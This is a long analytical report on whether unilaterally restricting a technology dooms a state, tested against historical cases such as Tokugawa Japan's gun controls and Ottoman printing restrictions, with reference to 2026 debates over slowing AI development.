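# Does Giving Up a Technology Doom a State? The Evidence from Historical Bans

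## What the claim says and how history can test it

Many politicians and company leaders believe that a state will decline if it restrains a powerful technology while its rivals do not. In 2026 they say this especially about artificial intelligence. When the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown, President Donald Trump answered, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). At about the same time, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, told CNN that Congress could not impose a moratorium "because China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*).

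The claim is about cause and effect, so it should hold for the past as well as the future. States have restricted guns, printing presses, ocean-going ships, germ weapons and supersonic airliners while rivals carried on with them, and historians know a good deal about what happened to those states afterwards. It is harder to work out how much of it the restrictions caused.

### The four steps

As a chain of causes, the belief runs like this:

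1. The ban keeps the technology out of use.
2. Rivals gain an advantage.
3. The advantage harms the abstaining state, meaning the state that practises the restraint.
4. That state cannot catch up in time.

If any of the four steps fails, the abstaining state escapes this particular danger. If soldiers and smugglers keep using the technology despite the ban, the state hasn't given it up, and its later troubles are no evidence about abstaining. If the technology disappoints, rivals have spent their money for nothing. Even a real advantage may not threaten the abstaining state if an ocean or an ally protects it, or if another weapon does the same job. And a state that suffers a first shock may still have years to lift the ban and copy what its rivals have.

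People who argue from the belief tend to argue for one step and assume the rest. Johnson's remark concerns the second step, and Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, argues for the fourth. In *The AI danger that matters most?*, a Washington Post column, Thiessen (2026) reports Brose's reasoning that the United States could always have closed a missile gap with the Soviet Union by building missiles faster, but a country that falls behind in AI may never recover, because better AI helps to build better AI. The general theory behind the whole chain is the selection argument, the claim that competition removes states that fail to adopt effective technologies or forces them to copy their rivals.

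An argument with several steps like this is less certain than any one of them. If, for illustration, each of the four steps has an 80 per cent chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the whole argument has about a 41 per cent chance of holding (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A 41 per cent chance of conquest would still be more than enough to frighten a government. But the claim that a state will fall is much stronger than the claim that its rivals will get ahead, so evidence that rivals will get ahead is only partial evidence that the state will fall.

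The meaning of "fall" also varies, because speakers differ a lot on how bad the harm will be. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in early 2026 that democracies need to stay ahead of authoritarian states and "not be subjugated by them", in a passage quoted in Futurism's *In Excelsis AI*. A 2026 Anthropic paper describes, among other harms, a world in which authoritarian regimes shape the norms and rules for AI. That would be a serious loss of influence, but a country can lose influence and still keep its government and borders.

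This report distinguishes doom from relative decline. *Doom* means loss of independence, conquest, or the violent fall of the regime. *Relative decline* means a lasting loss of wealth or military power compared with rivals, short of doom. Britain after 1945 is an example of relative decline. The distinction matters for the test because almost every great power has eventually lost rank. If every such loss counted as doom, almost any great power that gave up a technology would appear to confirm the claim.

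### What counts as restraint

*Unilateral restraint* is a state's decision to forgo or restrict a technology it could have, without a binding promise from its rivals to do the same. So a case counts only if the state had a real choice and its rivals were free to continue with the technology. People often count three other things as unilateral restraint.

One is failure to invent. People wove for some five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle, which speeds up the loom, in 1733. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, includes it among historical delays in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). But no government decided on this delay, and no society was forgoing a shuttle that its neighbours already had.

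Technologies also go unbuilt for lack of money or demand. Maas also lists nuclear-powered aircraft, which their backers gave up over risk and cost. A government that drops a project because it isn't worth the price has made an ordinary purchasing decision. But thrift and restraint can be hard to separate. Thierry (2026), in a Bluesky thread about technologies that societies stopped, cites the American supersonic airliner. Congress cut its funding in 1971, and in 1973 the United States banned supersonic flight over land because of the sonic booms. The 1973 rule is plainly a restriction, but the 1971 vote probably involved both restraint and thrift.

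The last is a treaty that binds all sides. Thierry's thread puts the 1995 agreement among the major powers to ban blinding laser weapons next to the American airliner, but the two tell us about different things. Under the laser ban no party had to watch a rival deploy what it had given up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause in AI development, draws the line clearly: restraint by one country leaves it exposed to foreign progress, while under mutual restraint neither side concedes ground to an advancing rival. Gan adds a condition, which is that each country must be able to act in time if the other advances in secret. Where a treaty partner cheats and nobody notices, the honest party is back in the position of unilateral restraint without knowing it. (Amodei and the other company heads who want AI slowed mostly want this joint kind, so they too may accept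 much of the belief about going it alone.)

### The counterfactual problem

In 2023 Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, warned that governments that overregulate AI risk the fate of the Ottoman Empire. He traced the empire's loss of its leading position to its rejection of the printing press (Hetzner, 2023, *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers*).

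The Ottoman Empire restricted printing, but it fell in 1922, after defeat in the First World War and nearly two centuries after an officially approved press had begun printing books in Ottoman Turkish. In between, it lost wars with Russia, took on heavy foreign debt and faced a string of nationalist revolts. The Russian and Austro-Hungarian empires had printed books for centuries, and they collapsed within a few years of the Ottoman one. An earlier press might still have given the sultans more literate subjects and a richer treasury, and the empire might then have fought its later wars better, but we can't determine that just from the fact that the empire restricted printing and later fell.

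To test the claim, we would need to know what would have happened to the same state without the restraint, but nobody can observe this counterfactual. The problem is just as serious for states that gave up a technology and prospered, since they might have prospered more if they had kept it.

Historians can rarely be certain why a particular state declined, but they can still rule out many bad explanations. They can ask whether similar states that adopted the technology fared better, as the Russian and Austrian comparison roughly does. They can check the timing, because a decline that began before the ban needs some other cause. The four steps help most, since each leaves its own traces. If an army lost a decisive battle, records usually show what weapons each side carried, and if the losers had plenty of the supposedly forbidden weapon, the ban did not cause their defeat.

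### How cases get chosen

The cases are a skewed sample, so even a perfect reading of each one would mislead. Writers retell the story of a ban when disaster followed it, because then the story has a moral, and they pass over bans that did no harm.

A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose states have imposed 100 bans, and disaster followed 10 of them. People later remember 9 of those 10, but also 9 of the 90 harmless ones. Disaster then followed half of the remembered bans, although the true rate is one in ten. Even the true rate counts every disaster that followed a ban, whether or not the ban caused it.

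Maas describes a related bias, in which people remember dangerous new weapons and failures of arms control but largely forget technologies that states proposed and never built. He concludes that people underestimate how often restraint happens. His argument is about frequency, but the same forgetting should also affect how harmful restraint looks.

Anyone who collects successes risks the opposite error, because a list of technologies that states wisely declined will fill up with ones that did not work. One of Maas's examples is Project Excalibur, an American plan from the 1980s for an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. He groups it with schemes that the United States dropped over risks and treaty commitments. But physicists doubted at the time that the laser could ever work, and a state loses very little by giving up a weapon that does not work.

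Maas's survey is the obvious place to start looking beyond the famous cases. In an online comment about the project, Maas put the longlist at about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and said that many of them needed much further analysis. The list covers restraint that states chose alone, coordinated with other states, or had imposed on them by outsiders. Maas also gave each case a subjective grade for how strong the restraint was and how well it transfers to advanced AI. In one case, people in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

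The main objection is that many of the candidates failed for technical or economic reasons. The electric car, for example, held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, and Maas attributes its decline to culture, because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. A simpler explanation is that batteries held far too little energy to compete with a tank of petrol until lithium-ion cells arrived decades later. Defenders of the cultural account can reply that the two kinds of cause are hard to separate. The electric car seemed feminine partly because of its engineering, which limited it to short trips and spared drivers the hand crank. More enthusiasm might also have brought more money for better batteries.

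That reply has some merit as history, but it does not make the electric car a good test of the belief. If the technology was worse at the time, abstaining from it meant giving up little, and the case fails at the second step for reasons unrelated to restraint. Maas also warns against the reverse mistake. When a state drops a promising technology, people assume that it could never have worked and conclude that the state would otherwise have raced for it. Sometimes that is true, but in other cases the state held back because of risk, treaty commitments or public pressure. The only way to tell is to look at what the decision-makers knew when they decided.

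AI Impacts, a research group that studies the course of AI development, has tried a stricter criterion. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but left it alone because of harms that would not fall directly on that actor. This excludes most technologies that offered little value, because someone has to estimate the value forgone, but it also makes the list much shorter. In 2023, the group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed three investigated cases: geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It estimated the losses from forgoing such trials during COVID-19 at between one and ten trillion dollars, plus 100,000 to a million lives. It listed eleven more entries, from airships to fracking, as "plausible cases" that the group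 had not investigated.

The stricter rule still does not fit the question here, because it would exclude a ruler who restricts guns to stay on the throne. He is acting on a danger to himself, but his state is as exposed as any other. Both projects also aimed to find out whether restraint is possible and what causes it. That bears mostly on the first step, since many bans could last even if many of the states that kept them were ruined.

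### Do premodern cases count?

Several of the best-known bans are centuries old, and evidence from a Ming emperor's shipyards may not apply to a modern government. In *No True Scotland*, Maas (2026) argues for including such cases. His essay is about premodern societies that took unusual technological paths, with or without a ban, but the argument also applies to bans. Maas examines the tests people use to decide which societies were properly "technological", such as monuments, lasting art, the welfare of their people or resilience against rivals, and finds that none of them is a defensible way to draw the line.

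The most serious candidate is whether a society helped to bring about the industrial revolution, but historians disagree about what caused it. If cheap coal was decisive, only choices about mining matter much, but if the spread of ideas was decisive, the printing press matters a great deal. Until someone settles that argument, we can't tell which old cases are relevant to the test. Maas also sees one advantage in slow-moving societies, where the effects of a single invention have time to show before the next one arrives.

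Maas's rule for admitting historical cases is to "rule in, not out". It leaves open how much weight each case should get. He grants that recent societies can teach us more because they are more like ours.

Older cases are also useful because outright conquest of one state by another has been rare since 1945. A sample of recent bans would contain almost no conquered states, whatever the bans did, so the belief that giving up a technology dooms a state would fail the test too easily. Mamluk and Ming rulers had neighbours who did conquer others. But the older record is biased in favour of restraint, because a society that its rivals wiped out early may have left little to study. Maas gives an example of how much can vanish. The Kushan Empire built wooden towers of 400 to 700 feet near modern Peshawar, and nothing was left of them after repeated lightning strikes.

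The table lists the main cases by date. A few fit the definition only loosely. Mamluk Egypt and Qing China neglected some weapons more than they banned them, and Ukraine gave up its warheads as part of a bargain. The table includes these cases because people cite them as proof of the belief, and leaving them out would bias the test in favor of restraint.

| Date | State | Technology | Kind of restriction |
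|---|---|---|---|
| From the 1430s | Ming China | Ocean-going fleet | Court ended the state's long voyages |
| Late 15th and early 16th century | Mamluk Egypt | Firearms | No general ban; the cavalry elite left guns to low-status units |
| Late 15th century to the 1720s | Ottoman Empire | Printing in Arabic script | Prohibition by the sultans, in the traditional account |
| 17th to 19th century | Tokugawa Japan | Guns | Central control over gunmaking and ownership |
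| 18th and 19th century | Qing China | Modern artillery and warships | No general ban; slow official adoption |
| 1865 to 1896 | Britain | Self-propelled road vehicles | Very low speed limits and a person walking ahead |
| 1870s and 1880s | Qing China | Railways | Official refusals; purchase and removal of an early line |
| From 1969 | United States | Biological and chemical weapons | Renunciation of biological weapons; long halt in making chemical ones |
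| 1971 and 1973 | United States | Supersonic airliners | End of public funding; ban on supersonic flight over land |
| 1987 | Italy | Nuclear power | Referendum |
| Around 1990 | South Africa | Nuclear weapons | Government decision to dismantle its own bombs |
| 1990s | Ukraine | Nuclear weapons left from the Soviet Union | Transfer to Russia in return for security assurances |
| From the late 1990s | European Union | Genetically modified crops | Strict approval rules and national bans on growing |
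| 2011 | Germany | Nuclear power | Government decision to close all plants |

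## Why rivalry between states should punish restraint

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, gave the selection argument its best-known form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No world government protects states from one another, so each has to look after itself, roughly as firms do in a market. States that do so badly suffer for it, whether or not anyone sets out to punish them.

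In Waltz's account, competition works through elimination and imitation. Stronger states conquer or absorb weaker ones, and governments that see what happens to the losers copy the weapons and methods of the most successful state. Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71 with a conscript army and a professional general staff, and most continental powers soon adopted similar systems. Britain, protected by the Channel, did without conscription until 1916.

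Elimination would doom a state that bans a technology, whereas imitation would only end the ban, because the government would lift it once the danger became plain. A state can save itself this way only if it can catch up, so the fourth step of the belief fails in every case of successful copying. Waltz did not think elimination was common and remarked that few states die, whereas many firms do. Someone who accepts his theory in full should therefore expect many abandoned bans and few ruined states.

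### Dafoe's version for technology

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, applied the selection argument to technology in 2015, calling it "military–economic adaptationism". Historians of technology had often objected that an invention only opens a door, and that people decide whether to walk through it. Dafoe agreed in a 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, but added that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

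Once a single group gains wealth or power by using a new technology, the others sooner or later feel pressure to use it too, even if they would rather ignore it.

Much of this happens without a war. Dafoe thinks governments imagine a future defeat and reform to avoid it, the way aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel to find its flaws without a crash. That explains how war could shape societies that rarely fight, but it also makes the theory hard to test. A government that copies a rival out of well-founded fear looks much like one that is following a fashion, and Dafoe grants that societies also imitate the rich and powerful for status.

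Dafoe attaches conditions to the theory, and the main one is scale. A historian who studies one invention over ten years will mostly find personalities, accidents and choices, while someone who compares civilisations over many centuries will find regular trends. Dafoe compares this to the sea, where wind and thrown stones explain the ripples but the Moon explains the tide. Competition also has to be strong enough to reach the state in question. Dafoe argues that for most of history a hostile neighbour eventually appeared, even after hundreds of years of peace, but that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era. Finally, some rival has to use the technology and gain from it, since otherwise the state faces no competitive pressure to adopt it.

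The claim depends heavily on the word "eventually." In Dafoe's main example, Tokugawa Japan, the pressure took about two centuries to arrive, so the theory could be right over three centuries and still be little help to a government in predicting the next thirty years.

Another of Dafoe's examples is British electricity. Britain long relied on small local power systems, which the historian Thomas Hughes thought suited its taste for local democracy, and it kept them until they became too expensive. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, but Parliament provided for a national grid in 1926, and much of it was running by the mid-1930s. The example does show economic pressure overriding a political preference, but Britain's delay made its electricity expensive without threatening the state's survival.

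### Hoffman's tournament

Neither Waltz nor Dafoe specifies how strong a rival has to be before neglecting a weapon becomes dangerous. The economic historian Philip Hoffman offers an answer with a model. In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (2012), he set out to explain why Europeans dominated gunpowder technology by the 1700s, although it came from China and armies across Eurasia had used it with skill. Other regions also had plenty of wars, so he attributed Europe's lead to the kind of competition rather than to competition alone.

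In the model, two rulers can fight over a prize worth P, which may be territory, trade or glory. Each first decides whether to take part. Taking part costs a fixed amount b, for things like a navy and a tax system. A ruler who takes part then chooses how much military effort to make, z₁ or z₂, and pays c₁ or c₂ for each unit. Each ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the total effort, so ruler 1 wins with probability z₁/(z₁ + z₂). If only one ruler takes part, he gets the prize without a fight.

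Ruler 1's expected gain from fighting is:

P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁ − b

Each ruler raises his effort until one more unit would cost as much as it adds to his expected winnings. When both do this, total effort is P/(c₁ + c₂), and ruler 1 wins with probability c₂/(c₁ + c₂). War requires fighting to be worthwhile for both rulers. Substituting these values into the formula shows that it is worthwhile for ruler 1 only if P ≥ b(1 + c₁/c₂)² and for ruler 2 only if P ≥ b(1 + c₂/c₁)².

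Suppose the prize is worth 100, the fixed cost is 10 and ruler 1 pays 1 per unit of effort. The outcome then depends on what ruler 2 pays:

| Ruler 2's cost per unit | Does ruler 2 fight? | Each ruler's spending on effort | Total effort | Ruler 2's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 25 | 50 | 15 |
| 2 | Yes | 22.2 | 33.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When their costs are equal, each ruler will fight for a prize worth at least 40. The prize is worth 100, so both fight. If ruler 2's cost is 3, he needs a prize of at least 160. Fighting for 100 would give him an expected loss of 3.75, so he stays at home. He stops fighting once his costs exceed about 2.2 times his rival's.

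Hoffman then adds learning by doing. Each unit of effort gives rulers a chance to discover an improvement, such as a lighter cannon or a faster drill, and they use the best one in their next war. More effort brings more chances, so closely matched rulers who fight often improve their weapons quickly, provided that they use the new technology heavily and can easily copy one another's advances. Early modern Europe had many such rulers. Where one power is much stronger than its neighbours, nobody challenges it, so military spending and learning by doing both stop.

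In the model, a ban raises the abstaining state's costs, because its army has to get the same result with worse tools. A small increase lowers its chances of winning, and a large one drives it out of the contest. But when it drops out, its rival stops practising too, so the rival's weapons keep improving only if it has someone else to fight.

A state without a near-equal rival can therefore neglect its weapons until one appears. Its rulers may not notice when that happens, because the states that overtake it may be improving their weapons by fighting each other thousands of miles away. A government that wants to know whether restraint is safe would have to watch distant wars as well as its own neighbours.

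In the model, a ruler who stays out of a war forgoes the prize but keeps everything he already has, so the model does not show that staying out dooms a state. This fits the great European monarchs, who seldom lost their thrones after losing a war abroad, but not a ruler whose own country is the prize. Such a ruler has more at stake than the invader. If he values victory at 300 and the invader values it at 100, he will fight even if each unit of effort costs him 3 and the invader 1. He then has an even chance of winning, but he spends 75 on effort to the invader's 25. Inferior weapons may therefore exhaust a determined defender rather than defeat him.

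Daudin (2016), reviewing the book that grew out of the paper, doubts that violent, glory-hungry elites weighed gains and losses in this way, and finds the formal model more distracting than helpful. Daudin also notes that people valued the prize differently, although the model gives both sides the same prize. Letting the prizes differ is easy, as the example of the defender shows. But nobody can measure how much a king valued glory, so with the right numbers the model can account for almost any war after the event. It is more useful for seeing which conditions matter than for predicting who will fight.

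### Andrade's objections

In *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2016), the historian Tonio Andrade doesn't dispute the algebra but thinks that much of the history behind it is wrong. He first notes that Europeans controlled about 35 per cent of the world's land by 1800, but the vast majority of what they had colonised was in the Americas, where disease accounted for much of their success. In the Old World they held Siberia and parts of South and Southeast Asia, and it isn't clear how much of that they owed to better weapons.

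Andrade also rejects Hoffman's explanation of why China fell behind. Hoffman argued that guns were of little use against the mounted nomads China mostly fought, but Chinese armies used guns against nomads from the 1300s onwards, and officials designed shorter, faster-firing ones for the purpose. Hoffman's claim that guns cost more in China rests on two prices from one northern source, written in wartime when guns were scarce. He also largely leaves out China's wars against rebels and pirates, which were among its largest.

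Counting those wars, Andrade finds that Chinese gunpowder technology advanced quickly in the warlike periods of 1350–1450 and 1550–1683, and slowed in the quieter times between and after them. It matched or surpassed Europe's from the 1300s to the late 1600s, except for a lag between about 1470 and 1520. China fell seriously behind only during the Qing dynasty's long peace, especially between 1760 and 1839.

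The objections seriously weaken Hoffman's explanation of why Europe in particular came out ahead. They weaken the part that bears on restraint much less, since Andrade also thinks that armies improve their weapons when they fight and neglect them in peacetime. In some ways the Chinese record fits Hoffman's tournament model very well, because the Qing stopped improving their guns once they had no serious rival. But Andrade's dates are broad, and a historian who sets the periods after seeing the record can make the fit look closer than it was.

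Andrade's evidence also counts against the fourth step. Chinese forces fought the Portuguese in 1521 and 1522, won, and captured some of their guns. Officials sent the guns 1,500 miles north, and by the following year workshops in Beijing were producing similar models, soon by the thousands. China had closed the gap by the 1530s, after lagging for some fifty years. It could catch up because it already had gunsmiths, armouries and a working government, and because the Portuguese were too few to exploit their advantage.

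### Inventors who can leave

The economic version of the argument depends more on people moving between states than on armies. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, has long argued that Europe's political division made it hard to suppress new ideas. A ruler, church or guild could forbid an invention in one place, but the inventor could move to a rival state that wanted it. Rulers could have stopped the idea everywhere only by acting together, and their conflicts with each other usually prevented that.

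William Lee, for example, was an English clergyman who invented a knitting machine in 1589. According to the usual story, Elizabeth I refused him a patent because the machine would ruin the hand knitters. Lee later took his machines and workmen to Rouen with the French king's encouragement. After his death, his brother brought most of the machines back to England, where a large industry grew up around them.

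If Mokyr is right, restraint by one European state did little to stop a technology in Europe as a whole, and it could drive talented people to a rival. Political division alone does not explain this, since India and the Middle East were often divided too. Mokyr gives equal weight to a community of scholars who wrote to each other across borders, so an idea suppressed in one country still found readers in another. This community also helped states that had fallen behind, because a country that had discouraged a technology could later buy the books and hire the experts, as Peter the Great's Russia did with shipbuilding.

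Carl Benedikt Frey's *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025) extends the argument to the computer age, but mostly to competition within economies. He contrasts Silicon Valley, where many firms tried different things, with Zelenograd, the centrally controlled Soviet city for electronics. Japan is a milder case. Its car workers were 17 per cent more productive than American ones by 1980, and about two-thirds of its industrial research went into improving processes. This focus on processes worked well until software became the centre of innovation.

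None of these states banned computers. The Soviet Union wanted them badly, and from the late 1960s it copied IBM's designs. It still could not adapt, despite being in one of the most intense rivalries in history, which counts against the view that competition forces states to adopt what works. It also counts against the belief about bans, because it shows that a state can fall behind in a technology it is trying hard to get. Frey's cases do suggest that a restriction will set a state back more if it prevents experimentation across a whole field than if it rules out one product.

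### Tests on many states

A few researchers have gone beyond selected examples and tested parts of the argument on large samples. The most direct evidence on imitation comes from Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System*. States rely overwhelmingly on technology invented abroad, and Milner and Solstad argue that leaders speed up its adoption when they fear attack or coercion. Using adoption records from the past two hundred years, they found that countries took up new technologies faster when power was spread among several states than when a few dominated. This fits Hoffman's picture of close rivals, but it doesn't show what happened to the states that adopted slowly.

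In 2021, Peter Turchin and colleagues traced military technologies from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution using Seshat, a databank in which historians and archaeologists code the features of past societies century by century. The best predictors of progress were world population, connections between regions, and enabling advances such as ironworking and horse riding. A state's size and the sophistication of its government made little difference. Weapons seem to have spread mainly through contact, as one would expect if societies copied their neighbours.

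In 2022 the same group asked what made societies larger and more complex. They tested 17 possible causes, including warfare, farming, religion and class conflict, in more than 100,000 combinations, and checked whether each factor in one century helped predict complexity in a later one. The best model combined more productive farming with the spread of military technology, especially cavalry and iron weapons in the first millennium BCE.

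This is the strongest statistical support for Dafoe's long-run claim. But evidence about early societies is full of gaps, and in 2021 the Seshat team had to retract a well-known paper on religion after critics showed that it had treated missing evidence as evidence of absence. The larger problem is that the databank follows regions over centuries rather than individual states. A region's score rises whether its original rulers adopted cavalry in time and survived or another people conquered them and built a bigger state on the same land. The results therefore support selection in general, but they don't separate elimination from imitation or isolate states that refused a technology they could have had.

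In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000. Of these, 66 disappeared, 50 of them by violence. Violence therefore eliminated nearly a quarter of all states in less than two centuries. Waltz's low death rate is low only compared with that of businesses, and a government in 1850 had good reason to fear conquest.

But Fazal's main explanation was a state's position between rivals, not weak technology. The states in most danger were buffer states, which lay between two rivals. Each rival feared that the other would take the land first, so both had a reason to strike even if the buffer state had done nothing to provoke them. Other cases also fit poorly with the idea that states die because they reject useful inventions. Prussia annexed Hanover in 1866, and the Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania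 in 1940. All four were much smaller than the states that annexed them, and it is hard to think of a weapon within their means that would have saved them. Fazal did not code which states had restrained a technology, so we can't calculate a death rate for abstaining states from her figures, but they do show that a state's neighbours can matter more than its own choices about weapons.

Violent state death almost ceased after 1945. South Vietnam was an exception, falling in 1975 despite having one of the largest air forces in the world. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but a US-led coalition restored Kuwait's independence about seven months later. Fazal credits the decline to a norm against conquest that the United States promoted and sometimes enforced. Nuclear weapons and the declining value of captured land probably also helped.

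Falling behind in technology therefore leads to outright conquest much less often for modern states than it did in Hanover's time. A state that lags can still be coerced or lose markets, but the usual result is relative decline. It is uncertain how long this protection from conquest will last, because it depends partly on what powerful states are willing to defend. Russia failed to take Kyiv in 2022, but it did try to overthrow the government of a large European country by force.

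## Guns in Tokugawa Japan and printing in the Ottoman Empire: did the bans stop the technology?

A ban can doom a state only if it keeps the technology out of use, the first of the four steps. It is doubtful that the bans did this in either of the two most cited premodern cases, guns in Tokugawa Japan and printing in the Ottoman Empire.

### Perrin's thesis

In the traditional account, Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, when regional lords had been at war for decades. Japanese smiths were copying them within two years, and by the 1590s gunners made up about 30 per cent of the country's armies. The wars ended soon after 1600 with the victory of Tokugawa Ieyasu, whose family ruled as shoguns, or military rulers, until 1867.

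In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that the Japanese went back from guns to swords. After a rebellion in 1637, they hardly used guns for more than two hundred years. In Perrin's account, warriors disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman, and the shoguns put gunmaking under central control and ordered fewer and fewer guns. Meanwhile, Japan stayed independent and its economy grew. Perrin, writing during the nuclear arms race, concluded that a country can give up an advanced weapon without coming to harm.

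From the 1980s, Japanese historians, among them Hisashi Fujiki, Koichi Takei and Manabu Tsukamoto, found evidence of guns all over Tokugawa Japan in the records of its domains, the territories that regional lords governed. Yet the story that Japan had given up its guns spread widely in English. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, found it in academic work on arms control, in a BBC report and on both sides of the American gun debate. Supporters of gun control cited Japan as a success. The gun-rights advocate David Kopel also accepted that the guns had gone, but argued that the policy had worked because Japan was an isolated dictatorship.

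### What the Sword Hunt collected

The supposed disarmament began before the Tokugawa, when the warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi issued a 1588 order known as the Sword Hunt. Its first article required villagers to hand over their swords, short swords, bows, spears, guns and any other weapons. The second mentioned only swords and short swords, which made up most of what officials collected. A list from Kaga province records 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords, 160 spears and no guns. Another, from 1590, has 2,730 short swords and 26 guns.

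Fujiki's explanation, as Enomoto reports it, is that Hideyoshi mainly wanted to separate warriors from everyone else. A pair of swords at the belt showed a man's rank, so the order regulated who could carry swords in public. A gun kept in a farmhouse did not blur class differences in the same way. Hideyoshi seems to have banned firing guns in three areas near his castle, but people there could still keep their guns.

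The Tokugawa shoguns regulated guns more seriously and worried most about rival lords. From 1607, gunmakers in Nagahama, one of the main centres of gunmaking, had to report to the government before they sold a gun. The shogunate later paid them a salary whether they made guns or not, so they would not need to sell in secret. Guards on the roads to Edo (now Tokyo), the shogun's capital, watched for guns being brought into the city. They also watched for lords' wives trying to leave, because the shogun kept them there as hostages.

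### Guns on the farm

Villagers needed guns to stop boar, deer and monkeys from eating their crops. Officials licensed some guns for hunting and others for scaring animals, often with powder but no ball, and allowed a small number for self-defence. The historian David Howell, who also rejects Perrin's account, argues that for most of the period people thought of guns more as farm implements than as weapons. Villages ran much of the licensing themselves. Enomoto notes that when one man asked to keep his gun for another year, the village gave it to someone else because his neighbours thought he was selfish.

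The table gives some of the counts that Enomoto collected from the work of Fujiki and Takei.

| Place | Year | Guns held by villagers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto domain, main districts | 1634 | 1,630 | |
| Kumamoto domain, main districts | 1641 | 2,173 | |
| Matsumoto domain | 1687 | Over 1,000 | 200 held by the domain's warriors |
| Shiiba mountain villages | 1745 | 436 | 955 households |
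| Shiiba mountain villages | 1836 | 586 | |
| Mibu domain | 1863 | 158 | In 1633 the lord had to keep 80 ready for war |

The aftermath of the 1637 rebellion, from which Perrin dated the end of the gun, fits the thesis even less well. The rebels were mostly villagers from Shimabara and Amakusa in the south-west, and many could shoot well because they hunted. After the shogun's armies killed most of them, a local lord took 324 guns from the survivors in his lands. The shogunate dismissed him for failing to prevent the revolt, and in 1639 his successor gave the guns back.

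These counts come from places whose registers survived, not from a random sample, and mountain villages with many wild animals probably had more guns than most. One estimate for the whole country is 150,000 to 200,000 guns, or one for every 150 to 200 people in a population of about 30 million. But the estimate is based on the number of warriors, so it may leave out a great many guns in villages.

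The government also enforced its gun controls. In the 1680s the shogun Tsunayoshi extended strict licensing from the region around Edo to the rest of the country. The Matsumoto figure appears to come from an inspection in this period, when officials counted 1,040 village guns and took away 500 of them. Officials in the domains of Owari and Kishū confiscated rather more guns than they licensed. Some of the best evidence that villagers had guns is therefore also evidence that the government could remove them when it tried.

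The pressure didn't last. Later shoguns let villages apply for as many guns as they needed to protect their fields, and local smiths supplied unregistered ones. In the late 1830s, inspectors found hidden guns in 498 villages around Edo and mostly registered them instead of punishing the owners. Enomoto traces Japan's strict modern gun law to the American-led occupation after 1945, which ordered the Japanese police to disarm the population, rather than to Tokugawa controls.

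Tokugawa Japan reduced the number of guns and controlled who had them, but it never gave them up, so the first step fails for guns as such.

### What did stop

Perrin was right that Japanese armies stopped fighting wars with guns and that Japanese smiths largely stopped improving them. Smiths in Sakai, one of the two great gunmaking centres, made 3,883 guns in 1653 but only about 500 a year by around 1700. Japanese guns remained matchlocks, which fire when a burning cord touches the powder. European armies replaced the matchlock around 1700 with the flintlock, which makes its own spark. The Japanese knew of flintlocks by 1643, and their shogun received one from a Dutch captain in 1721, but they treated them as gifts and curiosities.

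Warriors in Tokugawa Japan kept their guns and found new uses for them. In *Tools and regalia*, Galindo García (2026) describes how the same kind of weapon could be a tool for one owner and a mark of status for another. From 1620 the shogun's New Year ceremonies included a gun salute. By the end of the period, schools of marksmanship had produced more than 200 scrolls, and warriors who practised marksmanship as an ancestral art had no reason to want a different gun.

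People also stopped shooting at each other. In 1610 the shogunate threatened to wipe out any village that used bows, spears or guns in a quarrel over land or water. Lords and villagers also seem to have had an unspoken agreement. Villagers protesting against their taxes brought guns to fire as signals, and their lords generally did not fire on them. These limits on using guns held up better than the limits on owning them.

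Guns stopped improving mainly because Japan was at peace. *Guns and Government* (Morillo 1995) treats the warring domains of the sixteenth century as separate states, much like those of Europe. Unification left the lords with their lands and soldiers but ended the wars between them, and weapons almost stopped developing. By 1640 the shogunate had also closed Japan to most foreigners, so few new ideas arrived from outside. Hoffman's tournament model would predict this stagnation for rulers with no rival of similar strength to fight. Guns also stagnated in Qing China during its long peace, even though it had no general ban on them, which suggests that peace alone can have this effect.

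But in Japan the controls also helped to keep the peace. The shoguns limited the lords' castles, ships and weapons, and made them spend long periods in Edo with a large and expensive retinue, which left them less money for war. The rules also gave gunsmiths little reason to invent anything. Smiths in the Nagahama district could not take private orders until 1731, and those in Sakai could not until 1746. So the restrictions probably slowed improvement somewhat. But even if the smiths had been free to sell to boar hunters, they seem unlikely to have kept pace with smiths who supplied the armies of Louis XIV.

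### Did Japan come to no harm?

Jean-Pascal Bassino, Stephen Broadberry and colleagues estimated in 2019 that Japanese income per person grew by about a third between 1600 and the 1840s, nearly all of it after 1720. Angus Maddison's older figures imply a rise of about 30 per cent from 1600 to 1850. Both estimates are partly guesswork, because tax records cover rice much more fully than crafts and trade. The population also nearly doubled between 1600 and the 1720s, so the total economy grew much more than income per person.

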